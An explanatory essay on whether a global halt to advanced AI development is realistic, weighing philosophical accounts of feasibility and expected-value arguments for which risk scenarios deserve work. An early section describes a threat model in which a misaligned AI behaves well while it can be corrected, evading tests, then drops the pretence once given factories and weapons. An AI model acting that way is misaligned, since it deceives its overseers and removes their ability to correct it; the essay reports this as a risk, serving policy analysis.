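# Is a global halt to advanced AI development realistic, and should feasibility decide which AI risk scenarios get attention?

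## What a global halt to AI development would be, and why some people call for one

A global halt to AI development is a proposed policy under which every country able to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would stop developing it beyond a set level of capability and enforce that limit on the companies and laboratories in its territory. No government has adopted such a policy. People who call for a halt expect AI companies to build superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Others share some of this worry but reject a halt, often because they think the great powers would never agree to one.

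Superintelligence does not exist yet, but several companies are openly trying to build it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. In August 2026, he described to Lawfare how the companies might get there. AI systems already write much of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers. If AI took over the rest of the research, each generation of AI would design the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress could become far faster than human researchers have managed.

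The case that this could end in human extinction rests on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers currently train a system and then judge it largely by its behavior. A misaligned system that understood its situation could behave well for as long as people were able to correct it, so tests would miss the fault until it was too late to fix. Recursive self-improvement would add to the risk because people would rely on each generation of AI to align the next. Kokotajlo argues that this process already fails at the first step because today's systems are not aligned. Eventually, AI systems could out-plan any human opponent. Once companies and governments had given misaligned systems of this kind enough factories and weapons, the systems would no longer need to pretend, and nothing in their goals would require keeping humans alive. Others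 doubt the argument mainly because they do not expect AI to become that powerful, at least not soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the loudest objection to slowing AI down. He quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like Lee, who do not.

Someone who expects superintelligence may still prefer building it carefully to halting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks become "very small" if developers and governments make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is partly fair, though the other side's estimates are judgements too. Kokotajlo thinks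 developers who race to superintelligence will most likely lose control of it. He grants that others put the chance nearer 10 percent, but finds even that frightening enough.

The case for a halt depends more on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe than on the exact odds. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explained why a few months would not be enough. Developers cannot simply test for a fault that the system is hiding. They would probably have to stop several times and redo training runs with a different design. Safety measures also take time. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers without AI's help.

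If that is right, no single country can provide enough time on its own. Kokotajlo puts the lead of American companies over Chinese ones at something like six months, which is too short for safety work that needs years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, concludes that getting the risk very low probably requires international coordination. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that humans working on alignment with AI systems would converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest course is to back off from superintelligence for as long as anything like modern methods is the only way to build it. Together, the two claims imply that the work has to stop everywhere.

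### Halts, pauses, slowdowns, bans and delays

Writers use terms such as "halt" loosely. Kokotajlo admits to lumping together measures that restrict progress directly and rules, such as safety requirements, that slow companies down only as a side effect. For any proposal, it helps to ask who must act, what would stop, and when the halt would end.

| Measure | Who must act | What stops | When it ends |
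|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The governments of all countries able to build the most advanced AI | Development beyond a set level of capability | When the parties judge it safe to go on, which may be never |
| Time-limited pause | A company, a state or a group of states | Usually the training of more capable systems | On a date fixed in advance |
| Coordinated slowdown | The governments of the leading AI powers, at a minimum the United States and China | Only development faster than the agreed pace | When the parties lift the limit or the agreement breaks down |
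| National ban | One government | Development within that country | When the country repeals the ban |
| Delay by one company | The company's management | A training run or release of its own | When the company chooses |

None of these measures would require switching off the AI that people already use. Governments could forbid training new models while still letting companies run existing ones for customers. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet has.

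In practice, these measures overlap. A halt and a time-limited pause may forbid the same work at first, but the pause ends on a set date whether or not anyone has solved the problem that prompted it, while a halt continues until the parties decide to lift it. A coordinated slowdown can include complete stops. A national ban may be a first step in a negotiation. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want development to resume, as slowly as the race allowed.

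### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

A decision by Anthropic is a test case for these distinctions. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large amount of data. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would delay the run further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

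Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run resembles a small halt in that a leading developer stopped some of its own work for safety reasons. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, under the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he suspects the model slightly understates the effect. The effect is so much shorter than the postponement mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff and AI systems keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the later run can use them.

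A shorter restriction can have a larger effect if it applies to the right activity. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping up such a wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The estimated delays for the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for legislation are about two months for the first milestone and three and a half to five months for the second. These are medians of wide distributions, and the exact values are not very reliable. The comparison between them is more robust, because the waiting period recurs with every model and slows the loop by which AI improves AI.

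Suppose Anthropic had closed down its research altogether. Its competitors would have carried on, and since the American leaders are only a few months apart, one of them would soon have reached the point where Anthropic stopped. A developer that stops alone can therefore delay a given capability by at most about the length of its lead, however long it stays stopped. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays a statement in which Anthropic conceded that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Followers do learn from leaders, which raises the limit somewhat. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American progress also slows China's. A national ban faces the same kind of limit, set by the country's lead over other countries. A global halt avoids this limit because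 it also binds the runner-up.

Anthropic's delay gave the company six weeks to secure and align one model, which may make that model safer even if the rest of the world hardly slows. Amodei did not present the delay as a step towards a halt. In September, Amodei (2026) had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability, so that work on safety could keep up. The November essay says that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

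Supporters of a halt think that merely slowing down misjudges the kind of danger involved. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would not help the driver much, and after reading the November essay, Häggström put the proposed speed at 85. The analogy fits cases where nobody can tell how close the danger is, but it leaves out competition between developers, which is the reason Amodei gives for not slowing down alone.

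### Five courses of action

Much of the debate now refers to a set of lettered plans from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario of what the AI Futures Project thinks governments should do. The plans are listed here from fastest to slowest. Plan D is to race to superintelligence at full speed. Under Plan C, the United States uses its lead over China, a matter of months, to go slightly slower for the sake of safety. Plan B adds measures to hold China back against its will, from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and even military strikes. Plan A is an agreed slowdown, in which the United States and China both limit the pace of AI development and can each check that the other is complying. Plan S is to shut down the development of more advanced AI everywhere by international agreement. An earlier paper, Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), used the letters differently.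 It ranked plans from A to E by how much political will they need, meaning the readiness of those in power to accept the sacrifices a policy requires, and its Plan D is a small safety team inside a company that gives it little support.

Only Plan S is a halt. Under Plan A, capabilities keep rising until the mid-2030s, when the parties pause at about the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The researchers told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that people cannot hold off superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready.

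They still have some sympathy for Plan S. In passages quoted at length in *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, they write that the best version of Plan S would stop development first and resume it after several years of thought. They prefer Plan A because they fear that even a well-run shutdown could collapse into another race within a decade or so. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, adds that a long standstill gives a secret project more time to succeed. The authors say the choice depends on how stable a deal would be and on whether building more capable AI early in the deal would help safety research or endanger it. Soares, who expects that research to go wrong, thinks Plan A is worth attempting mainly because it might frighten world leaders into Plan S.

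The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo defends publishing it anyway, arguing that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good" even to an audience that will probably not listen. Others argue that because a halt is unrealistic, futures in which only a halt would avert catastrophe should not guide anyone's work. Their argument raises the questions of whether a global halt is realistic and, if it is not, whether people should therefore give their attention to other scenarios.

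## What it means to call a policy feasible

When Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible, he could mean that nobody knows how to enforce a stop, that stopping would mean giving up too much, that governments will refuse, or that any agreement would soon collapse. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Political philosophers know this problem from disputes over socialism and open borders, where critics often call a proposal unrealistic without saying what would prevent it. Since the mid-2000s, several of them have tried to define feasibility precisely.

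### Success if the agent tries

Much of the later debate starts from Brennan and Southwood (2007). *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* tries to make sense of the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Bare possibility is too weak a reading of "can". A person with no medical training might complete a brain operation by extraordinary luck, and no law of logic or nature forbids it, but the operation is not feasible for that person. Treating feasibility as likelihood gives the wrong answer in other cases. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter's hockey game, even though he could go.

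Brennan and Southwood therefore propose that an action is feasible when it has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". Going to the hockey game passes this test and the amateur brain operation fails it. The test also applies to governments and companies. If a president could get a law through Congress by pressing for it, the law is feasible even if the president does not care to try.

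The main objection is that some obstacles keep people from trying at all. In *The feasibility issue*, a later survey of the debate, Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and cannot bring himself to enter the water where someone is drowning. The rescue counts as feasible because he would easily succeed if he tried, which many people find wrong. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* argues more generally that a definition that assumes trying misses whatever keeps agents from trying. A coalition government that would collapse as soon as a minister raised a subject has a comparable problem.

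Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, suggests telling inability from unwillingness by asking whether any conceivable incentive would get the agent to act. Someone who would approach a spider to protect her child is able to approach it at other times too, but unwilling. An exhausted person eventually becomes unable to stay awake, whatever the reward. By this test, most governments that reject a halt are probably unwilling rather than unable, since a frightening enough accident would presumably change their minds. But the test counts incentives that nobody could actually offer, so passing it is weak evidence about what a government will do.

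### Yes-or-no feasibility and degrees of feasibility

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, keep the idea of trying but use two tests. The first is a yes-or-no test that rules out any action that conflicts with a hard constraint, which is one that nobody could overcome, such as a law of nature. The second compares the actions that remain. One outcome is more feasible than another if the agent who tries for it is more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints, which make success harder but not impossible. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith counts economic systems, political institutions, culture and other people's motives among the soft constraints.

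Lawford-Smith also states the two tests in symbols, where P(O | A) is the probability of an outcome O given an action A. The outcome is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action for which P(O | A) is greater than zero. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that makes O most likely.

Suppose a vineyard's grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union could almost certainly save the harvest, and a lone picker almost certainly could not. If any chance above zero counts as feasible, saving the harvest is feasible in both cases unless the lone picker's chance is exactly zero. The cases differ only in how feasible it is. This is one reason Lawford-Smith prefers degrees of feasibility to a yes-or-no test. A lenient yes-or-no test excludes hardly anything, while a strict one risks ruling out very good outcomes too early. An outcome with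 low feasibility can still be worth pursuing if it would be good enough.

Feasibility also depends on the date. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese now but can learn it by taking a class. Similarly, a halt that no government could enforce next year might be enforceable in ten years if engineers started building the necessary tools now.

Critics reply that the line between hard and soft constraints is a false one. Silva, who defends the account, lists this among four major criticisms of it in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. The critics might point to one of Lawford-Smith's own examples, in which the absolute limit of a construction budget counts as a hard constraint even though more money may arrive next year. Over a long enough period, little except logic and the laws of nature stays hard. The objection weakens the yes-or-no test more than it weakens degrees of feasibility,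 because a probability can take account of any obstacle, whether it is called hard or soft. A workable definition remains, in which feasibility is how likely a given actor is to bring something about if it tries.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

Critics of ambitious political ideals often say that human nature rules them out. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, grants for the sake of argument that people are too selfish to live up to such ideals, but denies that this refutes the ideals. On his definition, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. He imagines a man who dumps his garbage by the road and is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Estlund argues that this selfishness doesn't release the man from his duty to stop, and that it wouldn't release anyone else, even if all of humanity had the same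 excuse.

The same reasoning applies to governments. Even if the great powers will never agree to a halt, this does not show that they cannot, and it does not remove any duty they may have to agree.

In *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, Wiens uses Estlund's own definition of ability to argue against him. Some people make a good-faith effort to overcome their own motives and fail anyway. Wiens argues that such failure limits what a person is able to do, and so can cancel a duty. But good faith is hard to recognise. Stemplowska points out that people can deceive themselves about how hard they are trying, and that no list of sacrifices proves that they really tried. An outsider would have similar trouble judging whether a government that sat through three rounds of talks and then walked out had made a good-faith effort.

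Estlund's claim is limited to principles of justice. He calls an institutional proposal that ignores how people will actually behave "worthless", and in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) he repeats that he is not defending practical proposals. To explain the difference, he uses Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor has a duty to accept a book review and write it, but if he accepts, he will never write it. Many people conclude that he should decline, even though he could still accept and write it, which would be best. Similarly, it might be best for governments to sign a treaty halting advanced AI development and keep it, but signing one that they would secretly break could be worse than signing nothing.

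### Four claims behind the word "unrealistic"

Calling a halt technically impossible means claiming that it would fail even if every government wanted it, perhaps because nobody could detect a hidden training run. This is a claim about a hard constraint, though possibly a temporary one. Evidence for or against it would come from engineers and inspectors, not from opinion polls or diplomatic history.

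Calling a policy too costly is different from calling it infeasible. Some philosophers define feasibility by cost, but Southwood's survey gives a good reason not to. People normally stop considering an option once they judge it infeasible, but they should not stop considering a very costly option if the alternatives may cost even more. Someone who thinks racing to superintelligence could well end in extinction therefore cannot dismiss a halt merely because it would sacrifice decades of economic growth. Stemplowska, following the philosopher G. A. Cohen, separates cost from difficulty. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow on a bicycle is difficult but not costly to someone who likes the friend, while kissing a frog is costly but not difficult. In Stemplowska's view, feasibility is about difficulty.

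Most people who call a halt unrealistic probably mean that governments are unlikely to choose it. That is a prediction about political will, and the evidence for it is what leaders want, fear and believe about each other. It is also the kind of claim in which people most easily mistake "will not" for "cannot". Southwood lists treating the unlikely as infeasible among the common errors in judgements of feasibility.

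Finally, a halt might be unlikely to last. Lawford-Smith treats durability as part of feasibility, so the full question is whether an agent can bring about an outcome for a given length of time. The AI Futures Project's main worry about Plan S is that a shutdown could collapse into a new race within a decade or so. Someone could share that worry and still think governments may well agree to a shutdown after a scare.

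The chance that a halt happens and holds is the product of three probabilities: that it is technically possible, that governments choose it if it is possible, and that they keep it if they choose it. If each were one half, the product would be one eighth, so moderate doubts at each stage can make a lasting halt unlikely. But the stages are connected. For example, better inspection methods would make a halt easier to enforce, and would also make governments more willing to sign and less likely to cheat. The losses a halt would cause make governments less willing to choose and keep it, and also affect whether it would be a good thing.

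### How a halt looks to different actors

In Lawford-Smith's account, other people's motives limit what an agent can feasibly achieve, but the agent's own reluctance does not. For example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans emigrate to Australia, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because that depends on Kim. Southwood makes a similar point with Professor Procrastinate, who will never finish the work an editor sends him. The editor may sensibly avoid sending him any, but it would be odd for Procrastinate to excuse himself on the grounds that he won't finish it.

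When people say "we", it is often unclear who would have to act. Brennan and Southwood note that people often say "we ought to" when they have some particular "they" in mind. Similarly, "we could never get a halt" means something different when a president says it than when a researcher does.

| Actor | What the actor can decide to do | What a halt would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A single researcher | Develop inspection methods, advise officials, refuse to work on stronger systems | Almost everything |
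| A campaign group | Lobby politicians, organise voters | Willing governments in several countries |
| An AI company | Stop its own research, call for binding rules | Its competitors and the governments above them |
| A US president | Open talks with China, propose limits at home | Support in Congress, China's consent, other capable states |
| The United States and China acting together | Stop the leading developers, put pressure on other countries | Lasting compliance by both, and no third country that catches up |

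Actors lower in the table depend on fewer other people's decisions to bring about a halt. When an actor near the bottom calls a halt infeasible, it is therefore often describing its own preferences. An actor near the top has to take the preferences of those below it as given, at least at first.

A researcher can blame governments for refusing a halt and still plan on the assumption that they will refuse. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, imagines campaigners against the death penalty who know that appeals to human dignity will not move enough voters, but that the cost of executions will. The campaigners would be irresponsible to plan as if voters were better people. They may still blame the voters for not voting for the right reason, because the voters could do so.

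### Why nobody can simply "try" to make a treaty

The bottom row of the table treats two rival states as a single actor. The United States and China can each try to reach an agreement, but together they do not form a further agent that can try. Treating groups as single actors makes almost anything feasible. In Stemplowska's example, every person on Earth who is able to touch their own nose does so next Tuesday. If everyone tried, this would almost certainly happen, so the simple definition ranks it as more feasible than a football team's plan for scoring a goal. A halt would also count as feasible, because AI development would very probably stop if every government tried to stop it on its territory, even though the whole difficulty is getting them to try.

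Lawford-Smith avoids this result by assuming that only one agent tries, and by counting a group as an agent only if it has some procedure for deciding together. A treaty is then feasible for the United States to the extent that the best American offer would bring China in. This answer is sensible but incomplete. Southwood observes that many of the most important questions in politics are about whether a disunited collection of people can become able to act together at all, and that this does not follow from each member's being able to do its part. Some institutions also arise without anyone having been able to create them. Southwood suggests that democracy in Equatorial Guinea might only come about through gradual evolution. A halt could conceivably grow similarly, out of smaller agreements between parties that could not have negotiated a halt themselves.

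Stemplowska adds that each participant must be able to know what to do. In one example, two people are in separate rooms, each with a row of 1,000 numbered buttons. They can save a life only if both press the same number, and they cannot communicate. Pressing a button is easy, but if both choose at random, their chance of success is 1 in 1,000. Stemplowska concludes that saving the life is not feasible for them.

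Estlund describes a case, which Stemplowska also discusses, that is closer to international politics. A patient needs one doctor, Slice, to operate and another, Patch, to stitch the wound. Surgery without stitches would only make the patient's death more painful. Each doctor is going golfing whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to turn up alone. Governments considering a halt can be in much the same position if each expects the other to race and sees stopping alone as useless or dangerous. Stemplowska's conclusion that the two doctors cannot feasibly save the patient depends on their being unable to communicate. Governments can communicate, make their promises conditional, and check on each other. A treaty's feasibility therefore depends heavily on communication and inspections between the parties, as well as on how hard each tries.

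### The Electoral College comparison

People arguing about an AI pause have compared it to abolishing the Electoral College, the body of state electors that formally chooses the US president. A constitutional amendment could abolish it. The usual route requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50. No hard constraint prevents this, because the amendment would pass if Congress and 38 states all tried to pass it.

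That is little comfort to a citizen who wants the amendment. Thirteen states can block it, and states that expect to lose influence have a reason to do so. The citizen has one vote, and even a large campaign group would have to change minds in dozens of legislatures. The amendment is legally possible but unlikely to happen, almost entirely because the people with the power to choose it are unlikely to do so. Counting votes nationally is not technically hard or ruinously expensive, and the change would probably last, because reversing it would take another amendment.

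A halt, like abolishing the Electoral College, needs the consent of decision-makers who don't want it, but the two cases differ in important ways. A government could secretly abandon a halt, whereas no state could secretly bring back the Electoral College, so an agreed halt would be much more fragile than a ratified amendment. A halt might also initially need the consent of only the few governments able to build the most advanced AI, which is fewer parties than an amendment requires, though each refusal would be harder to get around. Supporters of either change need to know whether anything they do could make those in power want it badly enough to bargain for it.

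### The sense of feasibility that matters for choosing what to work on

According to Carey, people use judgements of feasibility for several purposes, and each requires different facts. To decide whether a government deserves blame for refusing a halt, we need to know what would have happened if it had tried. To choose a strategy, we need the actual probabilities, including the probability that the government will try at all. The argument for setting aside futures in which only a halt would avert catastrophe is about strategy, so its defenders can accept everything Estlund says about "will not" and "cannot".

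Southwood proposes in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that the purpose of feasibility claims is to settle which options a person should deliberate about. An action is among them only if nothing insurmountable stops the person's decision from determining whether it happens. By that standard, a lone researcher should not deliberate about whether to bring about a global halt, any more than about whether to end world poverty single-handedly. Defenders of the set-aside argument might appeal to this standard, but they need to rule out options such as spending a year on inspection methods or on persuading officials. The researcher can decide to do either of those, even if the halt itself is not the researcher's to choose.

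These options matter to the extent that they would change the odds of a halt. In Lawford-Smith's notation, that change is P(O | A) minus P(O | not A), where O is a halt and A is the effort under consideration. When A is one more unit of a person's effort, the difference is that person's marginal influence on whether a halt happens. It can be very different from the probability of the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of someone's work would raise a safety bill's chance of passing from 90 to 90.1 percent, and that the same work would raise the chance of a halt from 3 to 3.2 percent. The work would raise the chance of a halt by twice as much, even though the bill is thirty times as likely.

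Lawford-Smith's degree of feasibility does not measure this difference either. If that year of work is the best the person can do, the halt's degree of feasibility for them is 3.2 percent, even though the chance of a halt would be 3 percent without their work. The set-aside argument depends on the remaining 0.2 percentage points being close to nothing. Governments' reluctance is some evidence that they are, because one more person's effort seldom persuades several unwilling states, but it is weaker evidence where hardly anyone has yet tried.

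## The argument for setting aside scenarios that only a halt could avert

The set-aside argument is about where scarce attention should go. Most of the people who use it are researchers, funders or campaigners, and "we" means people like them. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. In some possible futures, the halt-dependent scenarios, only a global halt averts catastrophe.
2. A global halt will not happen, whatever we do.
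3. So nothing we do changes the outcome in halt-dependent scenarios.
4. Attention should go where actions change outcomes.

Therefore, we should set halt-dependent scenarios aside when choosing what to work on.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so a critic has to dispute step 1, 2 or 4. Most disputes are about step 2, where the words "whatever we do" are important but easy to overlook. Extra effort can change the chance of a halt substantially even when a halt is unlikely, so defenders need that chance to be more or less fixed as well as low. The claim that it is fixed is an empirical one about inspectors, governments and treaties.

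### Who argues this way

*Different senses of alignment by default* presents this argument most fully. The essay sorts opinions into five positions by how hard people think it is to align advanced AI, and two of these matter most for a halt. Under "Tractable Alignment", good research, plausible new policies and unusual care inside AI companies are together enough to avoid catastrophe. Under "Intractable Alignment", catastrophe is likely unless governments radically curtail AI development, probably by international agreement.

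The essay then introduces "affectable worlds", the scenarios where human choices have the greatest marginal impact. It ranks tractable worlds as the most affectable because attempts to stop AI development face "immense coordination problems and enforcement challenges". The author gives tractable alignment a probability of a little under 50 percent and intractable alignment a smaller but "non-negligible" one, but still focuses nearly all effort on the tractable case. The essay adds that this "doesn't mean ignoring tail scenarios".

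Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion. His 2025 estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7 percent, under strong international cooperation with ten years for safety work, to 75 percent if hardly anyone makes an effort. Even so, he recommends focusing most work on two of the less cooperative cases. In one, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. In the other, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Anthropic researchers likewise argue on the company's alignment blog that their plan deserves priority because aligning early AI systems is not clearly trivial and is probably tractable.

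A blunter version of the argument appears in *continue working on hard alignment don't give up*, which describes people who act as if alignment is easy "because if it's not we're doomed anyways". The post calls this understandable but argues against it. People seem to attribute this version to others more often than they defend it themselves.

### Ignoring, weighting and disbelieving

People who set aside halt-dependent scenarios may ignore them altogether, giving no value to work that would help only in those scenarios. Or they may still consider the scenarios but weight them by marginal influence, so that work on a halt scores low only if it would change little. The two approaches are equivalent when marginal influence is zero, and ignoring the scenarios is a tolerable shortcut when it is tiny.

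Still others come to think the scenarios are less likely because they are hopeless, which is a mistake. A fire brigade that cannot reach a remote farm in time has a reason to send its engine elsewhere, but no reason to doubt that the farm is on fire. How hard alignment is depends on how AI systems work, and governments' reluctance to halt development is no evidence about that.

Few people would knowingly treat a scenario as unlikely just because they can't affect it, but it is easier to start doing so gradually, after several years of working only on plans that assume alignment is tractable. This does damage because people use the same credences for other decisions. Suppose a company's safety team thinks there is a 50 percent chance that only a halt would avert catastrophe, and a 2 percent chance that a halt will happen. The team may be right to spend every hour on technical work, but it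 should still put the chance of catastrophe at about 49 percent or more. The company's managers need that number when they decide whether to build superintelligence at all, and the team will report a much lower one if it has stopped counting the scenarios it can't affect.

Several readers who commented on *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* gave a legitimate reason for finding a hard scenario less likely. They argued that newer training methods were working better than the pessimists had predicted, which made the hard view look false. They may be wrong about the methods, but they were arguing from evidence about alignment, which is the right kind of evidence for that conclusion.

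### A formula and a worked example

The weighting version can be written as a sum. Let c(s) be the credence in scenario s, and let Δ(a, s) be the change that action a makes to the chance of survival in that scenario. The value of the action is then

V(a) = Σ c(s) × Δ(a, s),

added up over all the scenarios. *Different senses of alignment by default* uses a similar product, which multiplies the probability of a world by the value of an intervention in that world and by the intervention's tractability. Folding value and tractability into a single change in survival is safer, since it is easy to count the same obstacle twice, once as a reason why the intervention would achieve little and again as a reason why it is intractable.

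In an example with invented numbers, someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that technical work suffices and a 50 percent chance that only a halt does. One unit of technical work, perhaps a year of a good researcher's time, adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival where technical work suffices and nothing where it doesn't. One unit of coordination work adds x percentage points to the chance of a halt. A halt, if it happens, leads to survival in 80 percent of the cases that need one.

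| One unit of | Change in survival if technical work suffices | Change in survival if only a halt suffices | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 1 point | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points |
| Coordination work | 0 | 0.8x points | 0.5 × 0.8x = 0.4x points |

The two kinds of work are equally valuable when 0.4x = 0.5, or x = 1.25. If a unit of coordination work adds only 0.1 points to the chance of a halt, technical work is 12.5 times as valuable, and the argument for setting these scenarios aside is roughly right. If it adds 3 points, coordination work is more than twice as valuable.

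The calculation uses the increase in the chance of a halt, not the chance itself, so going from 2 to 3.25 percent is worth exactly as much as going from 60 to 61.25 percent. Greenblatt relies on this distinction in a comment collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, where he writes that the AI Futures Project's Plan A "isn't likely to happen, but pushing for something like this seems worthwhile". In the same collection, Marius Hobbhahn recalls that when he first read the plan, he noticed how many unlikely things had to go right and concluded that it was unrealistic, when the obvious conclusion was that the problem is very hard.

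The current chance of a halt still matters indirectly, as a clue to how far that chance can move. Suppose a given push always adds the same amount to the log odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A push that raises a 50 percent chance to 52.5 percent would then raise a 2 percent chance only to about 2.2 percent. Raising a 2 percent chance by the required 1.25 points would take a push about ten times as strong as raising a 50 percent chance by the same amount. This is probably the best reason for treating an unlikely halt as a poor target. But political change doesn't always follow such a smooth curve, and a campaign that looks hopeless for years may suddenly meet a receptive government.

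The answer also depends on how likely someone thinks halt-dependent scenarios are. Someone who gives them only a 10 percent credence should prefer coordination work only if a unit of it adds more than 11.25 points to the chance of a halt, which is a lot to expect from one person's year of work. At 80 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.3 points. This may partly explain why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), many of whose researchers think alignment is intractable without a halt, moved away from technical work. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) expected to give policy and communications higher priority than research from then on.

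It is also easy to confuse probability with influence when listing scenarios by risk. Charbel Raphael multiplies the probability of each of Greenblatt's plans by the takeover risk under it. Plan A, strong international cooperation, has a 5 percent probability and contributes 0.35 points of risk. Plan D, the small team inside a company, has a 45 percent probability and contributes 20.25 points, more than half of the total. Plan D's large share does not mean that nearly all work should assume Plan D, because the best place to reduce risk may be elsewhere. Cutting the takeover risk under Plan D by one percentage point removes 0.45 points from the total. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A removes 0.38 points, because the takeover risk is 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. The gains are close, so the choice depends on which change is easier to bring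 about. Plan A is not a halt, but the same arithmetic would apply to one.

The size of each gain also depends on how many people already do the work. *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a 2026 essay in favour of raising human intelligence genetically, asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working on reprogenetics. The essay points out that people choose a field without checking where everyone else has gone. If they all correctly judge that one field matters most and join it, the other fields end up with far too few people. Setting aside scenarios that only a halt could avert could therefore be a sound choice for one researcher but a bad one if every researcher made it.

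### Effects that cross between scenarios

The two zeros in the worked example are convenient but doubtful. Even where no technical solution exists, technical research can help by showing people that none does. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenario planning for AI, quotes Anthropic's aim of developing better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of measuring how safe it is. In pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic writes, failure of the techniques would be a key sign that the problem is insoluble, and the measurements would make it possible to convince others of this.

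*What would we do if alignment were futile?* makes a related argument about foreign policy. Governments use tools ranging from sanctions to war against the spread of nuclear weapons. They don't consider such tools for AI because foreign-policy experts don't understand the danger, but clear evidence that current alignment efforts are doomed could change that. Suppose a unit of technical work also raises the chance of a halt by 0.2 points by producing such evidence. Its expected gain rises from 0.5 to 0.58 points, and coordination work has to add 1.45 points instead of 1.25 to match it. So someone who sets halt-dependent scenarios aside may still help in those scenarios, mainly by measuring and publishing the faults of AI systems. Work that only makes the systems more useful to customers wouldn't have this effect.

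Coordination work can also do harm where technical work would have sufficed. *Different senses of alignment by default* raises the concern that policies designed for an intractable world may backfire in a tractable one. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives some reasons why they might. A ban on new models that left companies free to sell existing ones could make them compete harder for customers before the ban ended, and any pause could entrench the companies already in front. The essay still counts a verified pause among the options worth keeping. If a unit of coordination work lowered the chance of survival by 0.2 points in the scenario where technical work suffices, it would have to add 1.5 points to the chance of a halt to break even. Neither correction is large with these numbers, but a clumsy enough campaign could do more harm than the 0.2 points assumed here.

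### When delay has value without a halt

Step 1 divides scenarios too neatly. Some that seem to require a full halt may only need more time, which a slowdown or a short pause might provide. Human researchers might fail in two years but succeed in fifteen. A delay would also give everyone alive some extra years, which a formula that counts only final survival leaves out.

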